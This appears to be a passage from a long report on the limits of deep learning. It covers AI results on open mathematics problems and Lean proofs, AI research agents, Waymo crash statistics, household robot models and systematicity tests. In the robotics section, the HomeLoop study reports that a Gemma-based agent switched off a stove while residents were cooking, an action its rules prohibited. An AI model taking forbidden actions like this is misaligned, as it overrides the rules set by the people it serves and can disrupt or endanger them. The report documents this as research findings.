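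Measuring such long horizons will also be harder. To time three skilled people on a one-month task, METR would have to pay for three months of work, and some of the people would fail. It already relies on expert estimates for some tasks, and the times for the longest new ones are also estimates. As horizons grow, the human times used for comparison will increasingly depend on experts' guesses.

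## Mathematics and research with new results

Measures like METR's time horizon depend on how long tasks take skilled people, so they can't cover open research problems, which no one has solved. But these problems can help test the old objection that deep learning networks can only recombine their training data. If the objection is right, deep learning could match people at familiar work and still never add to human knowledge.

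In a broad sense, mathematicians also only recombine existing results, since each step of a proof follows from earlier results by accepted rules. No result could count against the claim that neural networks only recombine in that sense. A testable version is that networks can adapt proofs they have read but cannot find a new combination that would take an expert real insight. A correct solution to a problem that specialists had tried hard to solve, and that was still open when the model's training data ended, would be evidence against this version.

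A problem that seems open may already have been solved. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who lists Erdős's many hundreds of problems on a website, replied that the model had found existing solutions in papers he didn't know about.

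### Hard problems with known answers

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems with known but unpublished answers. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of Tier 4, the hardest part. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, ten points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, in an OpenAI table that the software company Vellum reproduces. Epoch AI corrected the problem set in June 2026, so the first and last scores are not strictly comparable, but corrections cannot explain most of a rise that large.

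OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had the solutions to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems. If its models had learned those solutions, they should do better on the 28 than on the 20 that Epoch AI withheld. Instead, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 and 55% of the 20. With so few problems, the difference means little, but the results show no sign of cheating.

Even a perfect score would not refute the recombination claim, because somebody had already found the ideas needed for every problem.

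### How a computer checks a proof

Claims about open problems are harder to judge, since there is no answer key and an expert may need months to read one proof. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, removes much of that work. A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed logical rules. This proof shows that the sum of two even numbers is even:

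```
theorem sum_of_evens (a b m n : ℕ)
    (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first three lines are the statement that, for whole numbers a, b, m and n, if a is twice m and b is twice n, then a + b is twice (m + n). The last line is the proof, which replaces a with 2m and b with 2n, then multiplies out the right-hand side to get 2m + 2n on both sides. If a model instead generated the statement that a + b equals 2 × m × n, the kernel would reject every attempted proof, because the statement is false when m and n are both 1.

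The kernel checks only that the proof establishes the statement at the top of the file. If the author had let m and n be fractions, the proof would still pass, but the theorem would no longer be about even numbers, because every whole number is twice some fraction. A person therefore has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem. This is usually much faster than reading the proof, though it gets harder when the statement relies on long definitions.

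Translating a proof into Lean can take a great deal of work. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Experts thought the result would probably have been published in the top journal in mathematics if people had produced it without AI, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. The model's argument took 18 pages, and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain.

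### Sixty-eight open problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on 68 of the 652 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose the problems, looking for the most difficult and interesting. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with one attempt, $300 of compute and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

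GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. Counting all attempts, it solved five:

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
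| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Astra solved two problems every time, but all 172 attempts on most of the other problems failed, so more luck or more money at this scale would probably have added only a few solutions. The score may understate what Astra can work out, because a model that finds an argument but cannot finish the Lean version within the budget gets no credit.

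By 29 October people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them through a single OpenAI release that month, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The training data of every model Epoch AI had tested ended by June, before anyone had solved any of the problems, so Astra cannot have remembered its proofs. Bloom had also required that a solution to any of them be worthy of a high-level journal. These results refute the claim that networks can only adapt existing proofs.

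### A two-page proof after fifty years

The proof of the cycle double cover conjecture is short enough to show what a machine's new combination looks like. The conjecture, about fifty years old, is that every network of roads without a bridge has a set of round trips that together use each road exactly twice. A bridge is a road whose loss would cut off one part of the network, so no round trip can include it. For example, if four towns have a road between every pair, any three towns form a triangle. Each of the six roads belongs to exactly two of the four triangles, so the four triangles are such a set.

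GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved this in the summer of 2026, with 64 copies running in parallel for just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. *The cycle double cover theorem*, by the mathematician Johannes Carmesin, sketches the argument. It starts from a theorem of Paul Seymour's, which implies that each road can be labeled with three binary digits, never 000, so that the labels at every town add up to 000 if 1 + 1 counts as 0.

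Mathematicians had long known that such labels give round trips that use every road four times. To reduce this to two, the proof adjusts the labels around each town. The adjustments at neighbouring towns have to agree, which gives a system of linear equations. A standard argument from linear algebra shows that these equations always have a solution.

Carmesin, who checked the proof in Lean with two colleagues, confirms that it is correct. OpenAI also checked it in Lean, and Krystal Guo separately checked the core argument. Bloom praised the proof but criticised its missing citations. Specialists knew Seymour's theorem and the linear algebra but had not found this way of combining them in half a century.

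### What outsiders have confirmed since September

OpenAI's larger claims have been harder to check. On 8 September it announced that 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model had solved one version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is among the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the agents proved that a smooth outside force can make the speed of an idealised fluid become infinite. This took them 88 hours, and another model took 17 more to write a Lean proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

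Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen's team at the University of Cambridge later found different proofs in the Lean code and the written paper. The certificate for the code therefore doesn't verify the proof in the paper, though Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. It had posed about 4,000 problems and claims complete solutions to 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all those it tried, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result used as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues put the cost of that compute very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

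About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts had complete Lean proofs. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one invalidated two others that depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised fourteen more. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in his own field and considered seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some of the unchecked proofs to contain serious errors. He also asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*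 (2026).

One result with a Lean proof concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. Apart from some well-understood cases, all its zeros have a coordinate, called the real part, between 0 and 1, and Riemann conjectured that this coordinate is always exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model ruled out zeros with a real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, below 1/8. The positions of the zeros limit how much the number of primes below x can differ from the standard estimate. For x = 10¹⁶, a maximum real part of 7/8 allows an error of roughly 10¹⁴, while Riemann's 1/2 allows roughly 10⁸, ignoring smaller factors.

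Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The Lean proof has about 17 million lines. The organisation that develops Lean and the group responsible for its library certified the statement and the proof the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The certification covers whether the statement matches the real problem, though Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* said that week that nobody outside the team had reported making that comparison. Alpöge wrote that he does not yet fully understand the parts Claude worked out.

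### What remains of the recombination claim

Human ideas still guided many of these results. The Navier–Stokes proof relied heavily on a strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build a singularity from infinitely many layers of well-behaved flow. They had not managed to keep the outside force smooth when combining the layers, but OpenAI's agents succeeded. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, and then Claude, in his words, "far outpaced me". Experts told Scientific American that two of the best results in an August batch from OpenAI used recently published ideas without properly citing them.

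OpenAI's October proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces, fits this pattern too. It shows that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object, and five outside physicists accepted it on 10 November. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s", quoted in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The other half of the problem, the mass gap, has no comparable body of work behind it, and Witten guesses that a solution is far off.

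A narrower claim is therefore still defensible, that AI systems finish research programmes people started but do not begin their own. A proof of the mass gap by a machine working alone would be strong evidence against it. There is already some evidence against it. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model chose some of the October problems itself, because the questions were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this.

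### Why mathematics suits machine training

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts, and in mathematics a proof checker can score them automatically. A wrong proof wastes only compute, whereas a wrong dose or a collapsed bridge does much more harm. Go and chess can also be scored automatically, but mathematics covers far more kinds of reasoning and has an unlimited supply of statements to prove.

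The main difficulty is that a model rarely solves hard problems, so it has almost no successes to learn from. If it proves a statement once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 16 attempts has a 0.16% chance of containing a proof. If it succeeds a quarter of the time, the chance is 99%. For an early Lean prover, OpenAI addressed this by collecting statements that ranged from easy to hard. Each proof the system found became new training data, which helped it solve problems that had been too hard. It solved 41.2% of a set of school competition problems, compared with 29.3% for the previous best system.

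Such a system combines a neural network with a symbolic checker, a design some critics of pure deep learning favour. In the cycle double cover proof, though, the network wrote an ordinary mathematical argument that people could read and judge, and Lean only confirmed it.

### Research that no program can score

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. A scientist has to choose a question worth asking and decide when the evidence is good enough, and other scientists may disagree about both. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

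Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, and authors may be harsh judges of other people's answers to their own research question. The models were also older than those that produced the autumn's mathematical results. But the pattern agrees with METR's finding that models could not design useful new evaluations, and both studies found that the models' weakness was in judgement rather than in carrying out the work.

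The companies' own figures look much better. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" includes working under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Also in September, OpenAI said it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful runs on tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention.

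These measures show how much of the work AI does, but not whether it supplied the idea that made the work worth doing. The share of work led by AI could rise steeply at a company where agents write most of the code but people still choose every experiment. The figures are therefore good evidence that research is getting faster, but weak evidence that AI could run it alone.

### How deep learning could find its successor

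If deep learning systems become good researchers, they could research a better method than deep learning. This challenges the continuation argument differently than a slowdown does, because deep learning would lose its lead through its own success.

DeepMind argued that any newcomer would start far behind in expertise and capital. AIs that can do research would close much of the gap in expertise, since a company could set thousands of them to work on a neglected method at once. A company with 100 researchers might have two working on alternatives. If AI gave it the equivalent of 10,000 researchers in the same proportions, 200 would work on alternatives, twice its entire current research staff.

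Scott Alexander's rule gives deep learning an even chance of being replaced within 16 years. If discoveries depend on research effort rather than elapsed time, and AI raised yearly effort to four times its average since 2010, that period would also shrink, to four years.

The capital problem would remain. Agents can easily propose learning algorithms, but they need chips to test them, and 200 researchers with 2% of a company's compute would spend much of their time waiting. Small tests can also mislead. Agents that discarded every method with poor early results might have discarded the transformer, which pulled ahead in image recognition only with far more data. But AI research is easier to score than most science, because a program can measure how well a trained network predicts new text. Agents may therefore be better at finding learning algorithms than the two NeurIPS cases suggest.

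The same agents would also improve deep learning, and companies that have invested heavily in it would have strong reasons to use them for this. Which effect is larger depends partly on how much deep learning can still improve.

A successor to deep learning would refute the continuation argument only if it arrived before AGI. The objection therefore holds only if AI systems can discover a new paradigm while they still fall short of people in other areas. That is more plausible than it once seemed, because current models have uneven abilities. GPT-6 Astra has disproved conjectures that specialists could not resolve, yet it scores almost 40 points below ordinary adults on questions about photographs and short videos. However, finding a new paradigm probably takes a kind of judgement that models have so far lacked, and a system that acquired it would be much closer to AGI.

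## Driving and household robots

Most people find it much easier to load a dishwasher than to prove a new theorem, but for machines the dishwasher is harder. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern in 1988, long before deep learning took off. He wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to an adult's level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility.

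Moravec attributed the pattern to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. The old skills feel easy because they are highly refined and mostly unconscious. That also makes them hard to program, since nobody can say exactly how they lift a wet glass without dropping it.

Hand-written rules failed because people cannot fully describe how they do things such as recognising faces. Neural networks learned to recognise faces from examples instead, but examples of physical skills are scarce. People have written down their reasoning for centuries but have recorded almost nothing about the forces their fingers apply.

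Yann LeCun often points out that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that a ten-year-old can clear the table and fill the dishwasher the first time someone asks. In his February 2026 speech, he added that no robot can do what a cat can do, according to Hindustan Times.

### A learner's practice and Waymo's

California requires teenagers to practise for 50 hours with an adult before they take the driving test. At an average of 25 miles an hour, that is 1,250 miles. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened its service without human drivers to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Earlier that year it reported these totals for its cars:

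| | Distance | Multiple of the learner's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learner, 50 hours | 1,250 miles | 1 |
| Waymo on public roads | 20 million miles | 16,000 |
| Waymo in simulation | 15 billion miles | 12 million |

The ratios overstate the difference in learning ability. Waymo drove many of those miles to test its system, not to train it. A human learner has also spent 16 years watching how people and objects move, and still has a lot to learn after passing the test, since American teenagers have about three times as many fatal crashes per mile as drivers over 20. But these corrections are unlikely to account for a factor of 16,000, so LeCun is right about sample efficiency. Waymo can tolerate this inefficiency because it has to teach the skill only once and can then copy it to every car.

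### Sensors, maps, networks and rules

Several parts of Waymo's system are not learned:

| Part | What it does | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cameras, radar and lidar | Measure the surroundings in every direction | Hardware |
| Map | Records lanes, kerbs, crossings and traffic lights | Surveyed in advance |
| Recognition and prediction | Identify road users and estimate where they will go | Neural networks |
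| Planning | Proposes a path for the car | Mostly neural networks, with a separate check |
| Operating limits | Set where and when the cars may drive | The company |
| Remote staff | Answer questions when the system is uncertain | People |

Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, which gives the car depth information that language models have to infer from a flat photograph, often wrongly. The map also saves a lot of work, since a car that knows where a traffic light is only has to detect its colour. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

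In December 2025 Waymo described a single large network that handles recognition, prediction and planning, and a separate layer that checks each proposed path before the car follows it. Waymo says its remote staff give advice and do not steer, but the cars can still depend on them. When a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco that month, many cars requested confirmation from the staff at once, and some blocked junctions while they waited, even though Waymo's software can treat a dark light as a four-way stop.

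Waymo's safety record is therefore that of a hybrid system. A network with only cameras and no map might do much worse, and the record cannot show how much worse.

### Injury crashes per million miles

Through June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It also reports about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. The company counts every crash in which one of its moving cars hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault.

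| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

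Nearly half of the injury crashes avoided would have happened at intersections. A person turning left has to check several directions one at a time, while a Waymo car's sensors cover them all continuously. Front-to-rear crashes fell least, probably because another driver causes most of them by running into the Waymo car.

Waymo's researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, when the cars had driven 56.7 million miles. They estimate the human crash rate from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They raise the injury rate because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported.

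An independent check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion. The preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the description of every crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it, so they did not have to estimate how many crashes people leave unreported. By this standard, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. In crashes between two vehicles, a Waymo car ran into the vehicle ahead twice, while another vehicle ran into a Waymo car 13 times.

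The judgements were subjective, and only 64 driverless Waymo crashes met the standard. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that was based on only two crashes. Waymo's later figures, from 21 million miles in Austin, show 84% fewer injury crashes.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another objection from critics, that the human drivers in the comparison include distracted people in old cars, so the figures mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works. But when Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving the newest cars, which often have such features, and 92% fewer than drivers in general, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*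 (2026).

Empty cars also bias Waymo's figures. Nobody was inside the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, so fewer people could be hurt. The table includes some deliberately harsh corrections to these figures.

| Assumption | Human rate | Waymo's rate | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As published | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |
| People report every injury crash | 2.56 | 0.67 | −74% |
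| Careful drivers have half as many crashes as the average | 1.89 | 0.67 | −64% |
| Waymo's rate doubles if its cars are never empty | 3.77 | 1.34 | −64% |
| All three together | 1.28 | 1.34 | +5% |

Waymo loses its safety advantage only if all three assumptions hold, and the one about reporting is certainly wrong. So there is strong evidence that its cars are safer than the average driver on these streets, but weaker evidence that they are safer than a careful, sober driver. Waymo itself says nobody knows how many miles careful, sober people drive.

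Waymo has not driven far enough for a reliable comparison of its fatal crash rate with that of human drivers. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so average drivers might have had only three or four over the same distance. Waymo's figures are also weak evidence about driving on freeways or in snow, or about other companies' cars. Cruise, owned by General Motors, ended its driverless service in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Most of Waymo's competitors publish too little about their mileage for anyone to calculate a crash rate.

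Waymo's skill carries over to new cities, at least once the company has mapped them. In Atlanta, its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes over their first 5.4 million miles, according to Waymo (2026).

### How a robot turns a picture into movement

Most new household robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. One published design is π0, which the company Physical Intelligence introduced in 2024.

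Suppose someone tells a robot to "put the mug in the dishwasher". A vision encoder turns the images from the robot's cameras into tokens, and the model combines them with the words of the instruction. This part of the network has already learned from pictures and text what a mug looks like and what a dishwasher is for. A smaller network then takes the result and the current angles of the robot's joints, and produces the next 50 target positions for every joint, which cover one second of movement. The robot carries out some or all of that movement, the cameras take new pictures, and the process repeats.

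Developers train the model on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. The simplest method would be to predict the operator's movement and minimize the squared error, but this fails when there are several good ways to move. Suppose a bottle stands between the gripper and the mug, and half of the operators went 10 cm to the left of it and half went 10 cm to the right. The average, 0 cm, has the smallest squared error, so the model predicts it and the robot hits the bottle.

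Google's RT-2, from 2023, solved this by treating movements as words. It divided the range of each movement into 256 steps, each about 0.8 mm if the range is 20 cm, and gave each step a probability. The model can therefore give high probabilities to both left and right without choosing the middle. But producing movements one token at a time is slow, and gets slower as the number of joints increases.

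π0 uses flow matching, which works with continuous numbers. During training, the developers mix a recorded movement with random noise, and the network learns the direction from the noise to the movement. If the recorded movement is +10 cm and the noise is +2 cm, their midpoint is +6 cm and the right direction is +8. To choose a movement, the model starts from a random number and takes ten small steps in the directions the network predicts. Some starting numbers end near −10 cm and others near +10 cm, but hardly any end at the bottle. Figure AI's *Helix*, a model for humanoid robots, also produces continuous movements directly.

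Robots also have to react faster than a large model can reason. Figure AI's newer version, Helix 02, therefore uses three networks. The Decoder reports that one handles language and planning, while a faster one uses sensor data to control the joints 200 times a second. A third keeps the robot balanced. According to Figure AI's *Introducing Helix 02*, this network learned from more than 1,000 hours of human motion and from reinforcement learning in simulation, and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

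### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Company demonstrations usually show successful attempts, so tests in unfamiliar settings are more informative. In Figure AI's own test, its robots completed 56% of whole tasks in 30 homes they had never been in, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026). The company counted an attempt as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The paper also cites MIT Technology Review's assessment that NEO, a humanoid robot 1X sells to households, still needs a remote operator for most tasks.

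Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) tests a different kind of novelty. The company's newest model had learned to fold with other robots, but the company had collected no folding data for the type of industrial robot arm used in the test. The model folded T-shirts successfully 80% of the time. According to The Decoder, the company says this matched experienced remote operators folding shirts with the same arms for the first time.

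This human comparison is not very demanding, because operators control unfamiliar arms through a screen or a handset and feel almost nothing of the cloth. An adult folding a shirt by hand would almost never fail. But the comparison does help separate the effects of the robot's control system from those of its body. If skilled people also fail one time in five with these arms, some of the gap in this task comes from the hardware.

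Simulated kitchens allow more trials and a fixed list of tasks. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (October 2026) reported official results on the RoboCasa benchmark for a system that predicts the outcomes of possible movements before choosing one. The benchmark's maintainers ran each task 30 times.

| Task | Successes in 30 attempts | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move an object from the sink to the counter | 29 | 97% |
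| Open a drawer | 22 | 73% |
| Close the fridge | 16 | 53% |
| Load the dishwasher | 7 | 23% |
| Turn off the stove | 4 | 13% |
| Get toasted bread | 0 | 0% |

All six are in task groups that the benchmark classes as seen in training, so novelty cannot explain most of the failures. *RoboCasa365* (2026) examined a different model on the same benchmark and found that the model failed most at simple tasks requiring precision, such as turning off the stove. In longer tasks it made varied mistakes, such as putting bowls on the edge of the microwave, lighting the wrong burner and packing food in the wrong lunchbox. But it succeeded in 87% of attempts at sorting bottles for recycling, a three-stage task, so length alone does not explain the failures.

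The general intelligence of language models does not make up for missing motor skill. *CAPEX* (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a simulated kitchen robot. The 20 starting positions for each task came from recordings of people doing the task with the same robot. On three tasks that involved moving a mug or another object, Astra succeeded in 5 of 60 attempts. With the paper's method, which adapts the model's reasoning to experience, it succeeded in 31.

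Deciding what to do is a separate problem. *HomeLoop* (2026) tests agents that coordinate a simulated robot with household devices. An agent running Google's Gemma model attempted 174 combinations of task and home across ten new homes. It completed 73, compared with the 105 expected from its results in the main test house. A hand-written script had completed all 174, so every task was possible. One task appeared in eight of the new homes, and in seven of them the agent switched off the stove while a resident was cooking, which the rules prohibited. The agent had made no prohibited interventions in the main house.

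### More data or a different method

Robots have far less training data than language models. The largest public collection, Open X-Embodiment, contains about a million recorded episodes from 22 types of robot, according to the blog Live in the Future. If an episode lasts 20 seconds on average, that is about 5,600 hours, roughly a third of the time a four-year-old has been awake. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, or 200,000 hours if they average 20 miles an hour. A company with 100 full-time operators would need a year to record as many hours of robot movement as Waymo's cars drive in a week.

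If data is the problem, more data should help, especially from varied places. In 2025 Physical Intelligence tested this with an earlier model, π0.5, by changing the number of homes in its training data. Success in new homes rose with the number of training homes, and with about 100, the model did almost as well as one also trained on data from the test homes. The company has since found that as its models grow, they begin to apply what they learn from videos of people to controlling robots, which would give it a much cheaper source of examples.

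The π0.5 result also shows that once a model does as well in a new home as in a familiar one, training it in a greater variety of homes cannot fix its remaining failures. Nor can it help the trained system that succeeds in loading the dishwasher only 23% of the time. Better touch sensors, more practice at precise movements or reinforcement learning might fix these failures, and none of these requires a new paradigm.

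LeCun blames the method. He says generative models, which learn to produce text or images like those in their training data, work for language "because it's discrete" but "fail for continuous, noisy data". A language model can give a probability to every possible next token, but a video has too many possible next frames to list. A network that has to predict each pixel may waste much of its capacity predicting ripples in dishwater, which don't matter to a robot lifting out a plate.

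This objection applies more to predicting raw video than to controlling a robot. A vision-language-action model produces only a few dozen numbers at a time, and flow matching was designed for continuous numbers. In Physical Intelligence's π0.7, a second network generates images of the next intermediate goal while the robot works. The model folds shirts as well as the human operators, so it is too strong to say that generative methods fail. They may still be a wasteful way to learn physics, which would make data a bigger problem for robots, but not an unsolvable one.

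Waymo's neural networks handle continuous, noisy input over millions of miles of driving a week, which is evidence against the broader claim that neural networks cannot cope with such input. But a car is easier to control than a household robot. A car has to set only its speed and steering, and it has to avoid hitting things. A household robot has dozens of joints and has to touch things, many of which bend, slip or break.

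Current results therefore fit the data explanation somewhat better, although most of the favourable ones come from companies testing their own robots. Robots sold with remote operators could soon provide a stronger test, because every chore an operator completes in a customer's home can become a training example if the customer agrees. If robots trained on chores from thousands of homes still usually failed to load a familiar dishwasher, while operators succeeded using the same robot hands, a shortage of data would no longer be a good explanation.

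## What the rival approaches have shown

If more data failed to fix household robots, developers would need a different method, and several prominent researchers already recommend alternatives. DeepMind's sixth claim is that no mature alternative shows similar promise or speed. Whether this is true depends on what each alternative has achieved in tests, and on whether it would replace deep learning or only today's language models.

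### Recombining known parts

The oldest argument for an alternative comes from *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), in which the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity. A traveller with a phrase book lacks it, because she can memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

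Grammar lets a speaker form sentences without memorizing each one. With 20 names, 10 verbs and one rule for ordering them, a speaker can form 20 × 10 × 20, or 4,000, sentences, while a phrase book would need a separate entry for each. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thoughts are also built from parts in a structure. Neural networks adjust their connections to fit the statistics of their examples, and Fodor and Pylyshyn saw nothing in this that would ensure that a network able to represent "John loves Mary" could also represent "Mary loves John". They accepted that a network could run a symbolic system, but argued that the symbols would then explain the thinking.

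Nearly thirty years later, Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested the argument on recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word and were the leading method for machine translation at the time. In their test, SCAN, a network has to translate commands into actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk. SCAN has 20,910 commands made from 13 words. Lake and Baroni tried 180 network designs and varied which commands they left out of the training data.

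| Commands in the test | Best score |
| --- | --- |
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" alone | 90.3% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" alone | 1.2% |

The networks had learned "run", "run twice" and "jump", but could not carry out "jump twice". They did better with "turn left" because the turning action also occurs in other commands, such as "walk left". Extra examples helped only gradually. With eight combined "jump" commands in the training data, the best network got 38.3% of the others right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. Lake and Baroni suspected that people would need no such examples, but they did not test people.

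Even the successes looked strange, since one network could handle "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up in which convolutional networks did better on SCAN but still made unsystematic errors.

### A transformer that answered like people

Six years later the same two researchers reported that training could supply the missing skill. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) compared a transformer with 25 people recruited online, using an invented language. "Dax", "wif" and "lug" mean a red, a green and a blue circle. Other words are operations. "Blicket" puts the circle named after it between two copies of the circle named before it, so "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps the phrases on either side of it, so "wif blicket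 dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green. Each person studied 14 examples and then worked out ten new instructions.

The network was an ordinary transformer with 1.4 million weights. It first trained on 100,000 small languages with randomly generated rules, answering new questions in each from a few examples. Memorising the words didn't help because their meanings changed every time, so gradient descent could reduce the loss only by making the network better at inferring rules. Its weights stayed fixed during the test.

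| | People | Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that treated every word as a single circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The close match in the first row is partly due to the design, because Lake and Baroni mixed typical human mistakes into the training answers at about the rates people made them. The better evidence for systematicity is that the network from the best of ten training runs got every instruction right when it gave its most probable answer instead of sampling one. A version of the method also cut the error rate on SCAN's "jump" test from 99.27% to 0.22%, but it still failed every time on SCAN's longer commands.

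Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested the most systematic of the published networks on 100 new instructions from the same language, trying every assignment of words to colours. It got 51 right under every assignment and 25 wrong under every assignment. On one instruction, its accuracy was 62% when the colour it had seen only in isolation was green and 16% when that colour was yellow, though the choice of colour should make no difference.

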